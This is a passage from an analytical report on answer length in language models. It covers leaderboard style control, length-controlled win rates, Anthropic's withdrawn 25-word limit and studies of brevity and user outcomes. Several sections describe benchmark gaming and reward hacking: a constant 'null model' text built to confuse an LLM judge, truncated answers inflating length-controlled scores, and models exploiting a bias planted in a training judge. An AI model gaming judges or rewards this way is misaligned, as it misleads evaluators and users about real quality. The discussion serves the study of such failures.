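In 2024 Chatbot Arena began to adjust its human votes in a similar way. In the post *Does style matter?*, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tried to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, as Scale AI later did. Its terms covered the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists.

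Each feature is a relative difference, rescaled to make the coefficients comparable:

(amount in answer A − amount in answer B) / (amount in answer A + amount in answer B)

Before rescaling, dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/60 = 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, and 20/1,020 = 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. AlpacaEval would treat the two differences alike because it uses absolute length.

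In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer as variables. A Gemini model sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The table shows coefficients from both analyses.

| Feature | 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
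| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
| Emojis | – | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.0285 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.0258 |

Length has the largest coefficient, nearly four times the three 2025 formatting coefficients combined. If each rescaled feature has a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins σ(0.2381) = 56% of the time. The same advantage in headers gives a win rate of 50.7%. On Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a model that always had a one-standard-deviation advantage in length would gain about 41 points.

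The coefficients make the split between length and formatting look more certain than it is, because long answers tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The effects also varied by model, as the 2024 changes in overall rank show.

| Model | Uncontrolled | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
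| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while adjusting for length alone moved it up two. So formatting could affect a particular model's rank more than length, even though length matters most across all votes. In 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell after the adjustment for style and tone, and Claude 3.7 rose.

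Tone also had effects that a single coefficient hides. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the very negative answers were replies to users who had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. If so, the users wanted that tone, and subtracting its effect would penalize a model for following the request. Subtracting the effect of length would likewise penalize a model for giving a detailed report to a user who asked for one.

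LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and that length could accompany real quality, for example when a model explains its reasoning on a hard problem. It planned randomized trials to separate the two. Without them, the style-controlled ranking is best read alongside the unadjusted one. A model that ranks high on both is probably good. If its two ranks are far apart, its answers may have been padded, or they may have contained more useful information.

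### Short answers that cheat the adjustment

Correcting for length can inflate the score of a model that gives short, bad answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this on their own metric by cutting nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters. They left intact only the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered model's raw win rate was 3.7%, but its length-controlled win rate, without the penalty on φ, was 25.9%.

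The model lost whenever its answers were short and won whenever they matched the baseline's length, so the regression predicted that it would do well if all its answers were that long. The side-channel assumption is most harmful in a case like this, since the answers were bad because they were short and the adjustment discounted that fault. The penalty on φ makes the regression attribute losses to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw figure.

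Two simpler corrections performed differently. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. A length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for those where it wrote less. The variation in the table is the spread of scores across the concise, standard and verbose prompts.

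| Metric | Points gained by truncation | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 0.95 | 15% |

Balancing does worst under attack because a few intact answers can make up half of the score. Normalizing resists truncation better than the regression does but does worse on the other two tests.

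Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the instruction. Texts containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. A text designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%, and an automated search for a better opening raised this to 86.5%. The best genuine model with a verified result at the time scored 57.5%. The attack didn't require access to the test instructions, because a text tuned on other instructions worked as well.

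Most of that score comes from the judge's confusion, but length control raised it further. The raw win rates were 59.5% and 76.9%, and because both texts were short, the adjustment added 17 points to the first and almost 10 to the second. Anyone who read a single answer would notice the fraud, so the threat is smaller for a leaderboard whose operators look at submissions. The more general problem is that length control can raise a short answer's score even when nothing in the answer responds to the instruction.

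### Models tuned for the leaderboard

A developer can also tune a model directly to voters' preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena that was labelled "experimental" and differed from the one it released for download. The site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to revise their policy.

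The experimental model was among those that fell when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone, so the adjustment accounted for some of the customization's effect. But it can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure, and tone was added after models had already become more expressive. A model tuned on votes can learn any habit that voters like, including habits that the adjustment doesn't cover.

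Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules encouraged such tuning. The team was led from Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They examined data from two million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could publish the best variant's score and withhold the others. This is best-of-n selection with voters in place of a reward model. It favours variants that are better, suit voters' tastes or scored well by chance.

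To measure how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is slightly smaller than the 41 points that one standard deviation of extra length would add.

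Arena, as the site is now called, correctly replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. With intervals of about 21 points either way, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise. If 27 identical models had errors of this size, the best score would on average be just over 20 points too high.

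The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. Arena's argument is stronger for the part of the gain that comes from luck, because more votes reduce that part but not the advantage of a variant that voters prefer for its style. Arena thinks it is good to help developers find their best model, but that is true only if the model voters prefer is also the most useful.

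Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose prompts come from the site. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. The model beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9% with the largest share. Arena replied that the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge and no human votes. The experiment also does not show whether training made the answers better or taught the model to use a length and format that the judge scores highly.

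Singh and colleagues asked Arena, among other changes, to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena promised more modest steps. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants and withdraw them. To account for scores inflated by luck, a privately tested model carries a "preliminary" label until it has collected enough votes after its release. Developers who offer a model on the site before its general release must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, a rule aimed at cases like Llama 4's. Neither measure prevents a developer from tuning a model to please voters and then releasing that same model.

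### What remains in use in 2026

Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley-Terry ranking. The site publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page lists the style-controlled version of the text ranking from 28 October as the default view.

The adjustment doesn't suit every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made the unadjusted ranking the default for models that search the web in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently than votes in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added two more terms to the regression for votes cast during ongoing conversations. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same company as the earlier replies. An answer's position has nothing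 to do with its quality, so subtracting the effect of position is much easier to justify than subtracting the effect of length.

Researchers still report length-controlled win rates, as Kim and colleagues did in 2026. The original AlpacaEval baseline is three years old and much weaker than current models, so these scores are more useful for comparing training methods on small models than for ranking the newest assistants.

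Arena has begun to rank models without asking for a vote on each pair. Since June 2026, its leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, has used signals such as whether users download the files a model produces or have to correct it. These signals may depend less on an answer's length, though a user can also download an overlong report. In July, Arena announced AutoEvals in its *Product Changelog*. AutoEvals rank models using reward models trained on millions of Arena users' preferences. If those users' votes favour length and Arena doesn't correct for it, the reward models can learn to favour it too.

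## What shorter answers gain and lose

Votes between two answers don't measure most of the drawbacks of length, and voters often can't tell whether either answer is right. Researchers can measure cost, time, correctness and task success without asking anyone which answer they prefer.

### The price of 100 surplus tokens

The money saved by shorter answers is the easiest gain to calculate. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, at $12 per million output tokens from July 30. If Terra writes 100 surplus tokens in each of a million answers, those 100 million tokens cost $1,200. The same surplus costs $120 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model priced at $1.20 per million. On July 29, when Luna's price was five times as high, it would have cost $600.

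In a conversation, surplus tokens cost money more than once, because the model processes its earlier answers again as input on every turn. At Terra's input price of $2 per million tokens, 100 surplus tokens in each of a million conversations cost up to $200 for every further turn. After six further turns, reprocessing the surplus has cost as much as generating it, unless the developer gets a discount for repeated input.

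Readers' time is worth far more than the tokens. A hundred tokens are about 77 words of ordinary English, and *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) reports a predicted reading time of 233 milliseconds per word for AI-written text. At that rate, a hundred extra tokens take 18 seconds to read, or about 5,000 hours over a million answers. At Terra's price, the tokens cost 24 cents per hour of reading. Even if nine readers in ten skip the extra text, the rest spend 500 hours on it.

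Reading time doesn't fall in exact proportion to word count, though. The same study compared human texts with shorter AI rewrites. A model predicted that the rewrites would take 1.6% longer to read per word, so total predicted reading time fell by only 1.2%. This suggests that halving an answer by packing it more densely saves less than half the reader's time.

Longer answers also take longer to arrive. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separated the effect of waiting from the effect of length, using 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous models. Congestion at the companies running the models delayed some answers, so answers of the same length from the same model took different amounts of time. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base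 of roughly 22%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of waits, so slightly delaying a quick answer may have no effect.

Being slower did not detectably help an answer win votes, but users of Scale AI's app tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The French result supports the suspicion that those answers won because they were better, rather than because people took the wait as a sign of careful thought. It also shows a limit of voting, since a delay that affects both answers can't change which one wins, even if it drives the visitor away.

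The site's votes also depended on how the text appeared on the screen. When a model had already answered a prompt, the site sometimes showed the stored answer all at once instead of generating a new one gradually. The 265 texts that appeared both ways won 57% of decisive votes when shown gradually and 29% when shown all at once. Voters called the instant versions less complete and more often called them incorrect. A voter's complaint that an answer is incomplete is therefore weak evidence that anything is missing.

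### Text the model works with

A token that is useless to the reader may still have helped the model work out its answer, a benefit this report has not yet considered.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and it can use everything it has written so far when choosing the next one. Writing out an intermediate result therefore gives it more computation and a place to store the result. When asked for the price of 17 tickets at $24 each, a model that writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" has only an addition left to do, while one that must reply with the total alone has to do all the arithmetic before it writes the first digit. Some recent models do slightly better on maths problems when meaningless filler comes before the answer, apparently because the extra tokens allow more computation.

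This complicates the deletion test for verbosity. An editor can delete both multiplications from the finished reply without loss to a buyer who wants the total, but the model might not have reached the right total without writing them. It is therefore safer to let the model write the multiplications and then hide them than to forbid the model to write them.

Position helps to tell the two kinds of text apart, because working has to come before the result it supports. In the cyclist's forecast, the verdict came first and the warning about rip currents last, so leaving out the warning couldn't have made the verdict wrong. Closing summaries, restatements and offers of further help also come after the answer, so they are safe to cut, at least if nothing later in the conversation depends on them.

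Models that reason before they answer can do most of that reasoning in text the reader does not see, so their visible answers can be shorter without much risk. Reasoning and visible text are harder to separate for agents, which use software tools over many steps. Between tool calls, an agent may write a sentence about what it has found and what it will try next. The user may see this as a progress report, but it also remains in the model's input at every later step.

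### Anthropic's 25-word limit

In April 2026 Anthropic limited such text, then withdrew the limit four days later. The limit applied to Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's models read, write and run a programmer's code. Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code's work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, each meant to save time or tokens.

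| Introduced | Change | What went wrong | Withdrawn or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive | April 10 |
| April 16 | Limits on the length of visible text | Coding quality fell | April 20 |

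Anthropic limited visible text because Claude Opus 4.7, which it was about to release, was more verbose than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this verbosity made the model "smarter on hard problems" but also used more output tokens. Anthropic tried to reduce it through training, prompts and changes to how the product displays the model's thinking. In the system prompt, Anthropic added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

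Anthropic tested the new prompt for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it ran, and released the prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, its engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one of these evaluations, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt, and to introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

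A 3% drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, and Anthropic gave no margin of error, but chance is less likely because the drop appeared in two models. Anthropic also says that the limits hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the limits may not have caused all of the damage that users noticed. The complaints that began in March can't have been about the limits.

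Anthropic didn't publish separate results for the two limits, but the 25-word limit is more likely to have caused the harm. It applied to the text between tool calls, which the model writes while it is still working, and it had no exceptions. The limit on the final response applied only after the coding was done, and it allowed more detail when a task needed it. The March 26 bug makes this explanation more plausible. It deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw odd choices of tools. The bug didn't delete visible notes, but the model can use either notes or reasoning to keep track of what it has already tried.

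The case involves a prompt, not preference tuning, and the limits didn't apply to developers using Anthropic's API. A model trained to be brief might also learn to do its working elsewhere, while a model first given a word limit in a prompt has had no chance to learn this. But training for brevity can also reduce accuracy, as length penalties did in some of the DPO experiments.

### Larger models that did better when told to be brief

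*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Hakim gave 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), the small models (up to 10 billion parameters) did better than the large ones (70 billion or more). The large models' responses to these 115 problems averaged 202 tokens, and the small models' averaged 127.

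To test whether length was the cause, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small models and four large ones with three kinds of prompt. The first was the ordinary prompt, the second asked for a brief response, and the third asked for the answer alone. A brief response meant under 50 words for maths, ten words or fewer for reading comprehension, and a letter with one sentence of explanation for multiple-choice questions.

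| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct | Large models' median response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 197 |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 78 |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 57 |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and lowered the small models' by 3. Hakim concludes that large models make errors by elaborating too much. He suspects that they learned to do so from RLHF, because annotators reward thoroughness and larger models are better at learning those preferences. He didn't test that explanation by comparing models before and after preference tuning.

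The 26-point gain applies only to problems that Hakim picked because large models failed on them. He calls the reduction in the gap between small and large models an upper bound, partly because the four large models he chose were especially prone to the problem. He didn't test the brief prompt on the other 92.3% of problems. If it made no difference there, it would raise accuracy on the whole set by about 2 points (26.3 × 0.077). A 2.2-point drop on those problems would cancel that gain.

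Selecting cases where models failed also makes some improvement likely. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt would have produced the same wrong answers. Almost any rewording changes some answers, and because about 60% of the large models' answers were wrong, a change was more likely to fall on a wrong answer than a right one. Testing a reworded prompt that didn't ask for brevity would have shown how much of the 26 points came from rewording alone.

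A comparison of the five benchmarks suggests that the brief prompts changed more than the length of the answers. The gap is the small models' accuracy minus the large models', in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Did the ordinary prompt state the form of the answer? | Gap, ordinary prompt | Gap, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | No | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | No | 56.0 | 21.6 |
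| MMLU-STEM (science and maths) | No | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | No | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | Yes, "Yes" or "No" only | 23.5 | 24.3 |

A gap of 71.4 points means the large models got at most 29% of the ARC-Easy problems right, about what guessing would score on a four-option test of school science. The program that marked the responses looked for a letter in phrases such as "The answer is (A)" and counted a response as wrong if it found none. Only the brief prompt included an instruction to give a letter. The program could therefore have missed a right answer that a large model explained in a paragraph, and counted it as wrong. Responses also had to end within 512 tokens, so a long solution could be cut off before its last line.

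Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. This supports the program's accuracy on the full set, but less so on these 115 problems, because responses it misread would tend to look like failures.

BoolQ is the only benchmark whose ordinary prompt already fixed the form of the answer, and the gap there didn't shrink. Hakim explains this differently, arguing that elaboration is useful on BoolQ because the model has to combine sentences from a passage. But the ordinary BoolQ prompt asked for one word, while the "brief" one invited more text by allowing ten words and asking for a reason.

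Some of the effect is probably real. Hakim classified 100 of the large models' failures by hand and attributed between 41% and 82% of them, depending on the benchmark, to long and faulty reasoning. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the large models also overtook the small ones when both received the same clearer prompts.

### How both results can hold

Written reasoning helps a model until it has what it needs to answer, and after that it mostly adds chances to go wrong. Suppose a problem takes four written steps, and each unnecessary step after them has a 3% chance of replacing the right answer with a wrong one. A model that writes 20 unnecessary steps ends up right 54% of the time. A word limit that prevents those extra steps would make the model more accurate, but one that stops it after two steps would force it to guess the rest.

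Hakim's own figures are consistent with this. The large models did worse with no working (61.7%) than with a little (66.5%), and the small ones lost 12 points. Fifty words are enough for most grade-school maths problems; the ticket calculation, for example, takes about ten. But a coding session can involve dozens of tool calls, and a detail the model omits from a 25-word note may matter an hour later.

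The results are also closer in size than they look. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation and no drop on those it had run earlier. Hakim's gain is perhaps 2 points when averaged over all his problems. Neither result shows that a length limit makes models better or worse in general. Anthropic's tests showed no harm for several weeks before the drop was found, so a limit that passes one set of tests may still hurt performance on other tasks.

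Brevity can also cause errors on questions that need little step-by-step reasoning. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions in English, French and Spanish, some based on satirical articles. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. The correct answer is that no such plan exists. Instructing the models in the system prompt to answer briefly made 11 of them significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

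A model can reject a false claim in five words, as in "None, that story is satire." Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room for the nuance or justification a rejection needs. A request to answer in a few words may instead mislead the model by implying that the question has a simple answer, so the model names a country. If so, developers could keep the limit and add an instruction to correct false premises first, but the study didn't test such a prompt.

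### Whether readers do better with less

Shorter answers could also help people understand or finish what they are doing. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure this, and most that do can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences between answers.

*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) reports one of the few randomized experiments. Each of 103 programmers had up to three attempts to fix a short piece of Python code. They saw Python's own error message, a concise AI rewrite that pointed to the likely fix, or a longer AI rewrite that also explained the cause and how to reason about it.

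| | Python's message | Concise rewrite | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled programmers who fixed the code | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 5 of 12 |
| More skilled programmers who fixed the code | 15 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 19 of 21 |
| Average time of those who succeeded | 416 seconds | 325 seconds | 424 seconds |

Participants rated the concise rewrites as clearer and less demanding than Python's messages, but no difference in performance was statistically significant. The longer messages were meant to suit beginners, yet the skilled programmers did best with them, by a margin of one person, and also rated them as wordier. The experiment is too small to show which length works better, but it does show that people can find a message easier to read without getting measurably better at the task.

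A larger study gives clearer evidence for shorter replies but can't establish cause. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, examined 1,718 moments when students on a university AI course told a GPT-4o mini tutor that they were still confused. The tutor's next reply averaged 442 words. Each extra 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the student showed signs of understanding and 10% higher odds that they remained confused. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of the shortest quarter of replies and 6.1% of the longest quarter.

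Harder problems probably led to both longer replies and more confusion, so the two would go together even if length did no harm. The researchers also counted students who moved on to a new topic as having understood, though some may have given up. Students had about twice the odds of understanding when a reply included an analogy, comparison or example. If both associations were causal, adding an example would help understanding unless it took more than about 330 words.

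The length of a response seems to affect understanding less than how hard its language is. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found no consistent link between length and users' difficulty in finance conversations. Among responses that used hard language, longer ones were associated with less misunderstanding, perhaps because they had room to explain. Layout also affects how long people take. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small screens, any explanation slowed people down, but a structured one added less than half as much time as an unstructured one.

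Extra explanation can also fail to improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when given explanations, but largely when the AI was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate overall. This matches the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which long explanations produced misplaced confidence.

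Longer responses fare better when judged by user satisfaction, which rose with length in *MemUse* (2026), a study of 1,270 rated conversations with 29 users. The paper warns that length backfires when users refer back to earlier topics and get a long, generic reply, but its figures show only a weaker positive association. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rise in satisfaction of 0.18 standard deviations in a typical conversation and 0.11 in one with an above-average number of references to the past.

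Answers can also be too short. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 1 was far too short, 3 ideal and 5 far too long. The AI's answers averaged 3.4, slightly too long, and the physicians' averaged 2.4, which was too short by a slightly larger margin. Patients also found the AI's answers more complete.

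One response to such differences is to let readers choose the length. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), a paper on saving energy, proposes short answers by default, with more detail on request. It limits the proposal to factual questions and accepts that the ideal length varies from person to person. *Shorter and Simpler* (2025) reports an experiment with 194 people. Those who could change the length of a chatbot's answers to health questions felt more in control, and people who felt more in control tended to be more satisfied.

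Whether a short default saves time depends on how many readers have to ask for more. Suppose it saves each reader 18 seconds of reading, but anyone who needs the missing text must spend a minute asking and waiting for it, then 18 seconds reading it. The default then saves time overall if fewer than 23% of readers need the missing text. This assumes that readers know when something is missing, but someone who doesn't know that a beach has rip currents won't think to ask about them.

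## Whether efficiency and win rate can be balanced without gaming the metric

A developer can make a model's answers both shorter and more highly rated by improving them or by exploiting flaws in the rating. The second is gaming, which means raising a score without raising what it is meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes writing style, and length in particular, as what models most commonly exploit. Short answers can also receive inflated scores, as the truncated answers did under length control.

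Gaming a metric doesn't require intent, since optimization also favours answers that score highly by mistake. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake, in which the score either leaves out part of the goal or misjudges a part it covers. It adds that a simple score can still rank answers correctly for a particular task, so a flawed score doesn't always lead to gaming.

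### Why win rate per token is a poor target

Dividing win rate by answer length combines the two goals into one score, but a model can game that score by giving very short answers. A model that wins 30% of comparisons with 60-token answers gets 0.5 percentage points per token, twice the 0.25 of a model that wins 50% with 200-token answers. A model that always answers "Yes" in two tokens and wins 2% of the time would get 1 point per token and beat both.

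The ratio of win rate to length fails because each token saved raises it more as answers get shorter. At a fixed win rate, going from 200 tokens to 190 raises the ratio by about 5%, while going from 20 to 10 doubles it. A developer maximizing the ratio would make that second cut even if the model lost almost half its wins.

The ranking of models by win rate per token also depends on the baseline. Suppose model A wins 50% of the time with 100 tokens and model B wins 70% with 150. Per 100 tokens, A leads by 0.50 to 0.47. If the baseline were stronger by 2 on the Bradley-Terry log-odds scale, A would win 12% of the time and B 24%, and B would lead by 0.16 to 0.12.

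Subtracting a fixed penalty per token avoids the first problem. The 60-token and 200-token models then tie when the penalty is about 0.14 points per token (20 points divided by 140 tokens). This makes the trade-off explicit, but the developer still has to choose the penalty and, as with length penalties in training, no single value suits every request.

### Comparing models on a frontier

Developers can avoid choosing a length penalty by reporting length and quality separately. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If the only models compared are one that gives 60-token answers and one that gives better 200-token answers, both are on the frontier.

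*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to limit response length when training on maths problems with GRPO. Two methods cap the length of every response, and two others penalize correct responses that are long compared with the rest of their group. GR³ is the team's own method. The table gives scores and average token counts after 800 training steps. Most of the tokens are reasoning.

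| Method | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH500 (easier problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0, 12,885 | 87.2, 5,788 |
| Cap of 4,000 tokens | 32.5, 3,419 | 86.5, 1,438 |
| Cap of 8,000 tokens | 34.8, 6,684 | 87.6, 2,918 |
| Group penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4, 9,544 | 76.0, 1,349 |
| Group penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3, 10,412 | 60.5, 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0, 8,760 | 88.7, 2,405 |

On AIME, GR³ and the two caps are on the frontier, but plain GRPO isn't, because GR³ scores higher with 32% fewer tokens. Ranking by points per token would put the 4,000-token cap first on both tests, even though it scores 11.5 points lower than GR³ on AIME.

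A model on the frontier isn't necessarily a sensible choice. On MATH500, the stronger group penalty is on the frontier only because it uses 84 fewer tokens than the weaker one, but it scores 15.5 points lower. A frontier also reflects any flaw in its quality score, so if a judge favors padding, padded models will appear on the frontier.

### Evidence of gains on both

GR³ multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer, where most penalties subtract something from it:

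R(x, y) · 1 / (1 + α · L / L̄)

Here L is the length of the answer, L̄ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 1, a correct answer of average length keeps half its reward, and a correct answer of half the average length keeps two thirds. A wrong answer with a reward of zero gets zero at any length. If the penalty were subtracted instead, the shorter of two wrong answers would score higher, so the model could raise its reward just by writing less. Li and colleagues tried subtracted penalties of several strengths, and each time answer length fell quickly and task performance got worse.

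Multiplying a reward only makes sense if its scale has a meaningful zero. Bradley-Terry rewards don't have one, because only the differences between them matter. The team assumes rewards between 0 and 1 in its analysis, so a developer with an ordinary reward model has to convert its scores to that range first.

The method's best result in chat is the strongest evidence so far that a model can improve without writing more. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Plain GRPO raised the average to 2,343 tokens. Extra length can't explain the method's higher score, because there was almost none. The DPO variants that raised win rates at similar or shorter lengths also support this conclusion.

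The judge could still have rewarded something else that readers don't benefit from. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with a bias planted in the judge that supplied the training reward. Some models that learned to exploit the bias lost almost none of their Arena-Hard score, possibly because the benchmark's judge had similar preferences. In other cases the model never exploited the bias, so a flawed reward does not always lead to gaming.

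Results from a commercial product also suggest gains on both, though less clearly. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer responses with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. But a shorter answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong. In OpenAI's cyclist example, Sol's answer was 60% shorter. If that were typical and each sentence had the same small chance of being false, the shorter length alone would remove nearly 60% of the faulty responses. Errors per claim would be a better measure of accuracy.

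### When removing one bias exposes another

A chart of length against quality may not show that a third trait has become worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting a reward for one bias can make training exploit another, and that the usual checks can't detect this.

Developers check a correction for length bias on audit data, a fixed collection such as the answer pairs in a reward-model benchmark. The trained model writes different answers, so a correction can remove all correlation between reward and length in the audit data, sometimes by construction, and still leave one in the model's own answers.

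Lamparth and colleagues classify reward corrections by comparing a model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted trait changed besides the one the correction targets. A trait is unwanted, or spurious, if it makes no difference to true quality once the prompt and the answer's other traits are fixed.

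| True quality | Other unwanted traits unchanged | Another unwanted trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A length correction is a successful mitigation if it makes answers shorter and more useful without making them more flattering. If the shorter answers are more useful but also more flattering, it is a contaminated success, because the gain from brevity outweighs the harm from flattery. If they are more flattering and less useful, it is a harmful substitution. If the correction removes needed detail, making answers less useful without making them more flattering, it is an overcorrection. The classification can also depend on the audit data, because a correction fitted to human choices may differ from one fitted to a language model's.

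The term "contaminated" success is odd because the definition counts any change in another trait, including an improvement. A correction that made answers shorter, more useful and less flattering would count as one.

### What the theorems establish

The first theorem states that no score computed only from audit data can distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every audit answer.

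The proof uses an artificial case with three traits, which can be read as length, confidence and true quality. The reward is their sum, and the correction removes length from it. The traits are uncorrelated in the audit data. The table shows the correction's effect, with β at 1, on four starting models whose own answers combine the traits differently. The 0.1 in the third row is one of a range of values for which the proof works.

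| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

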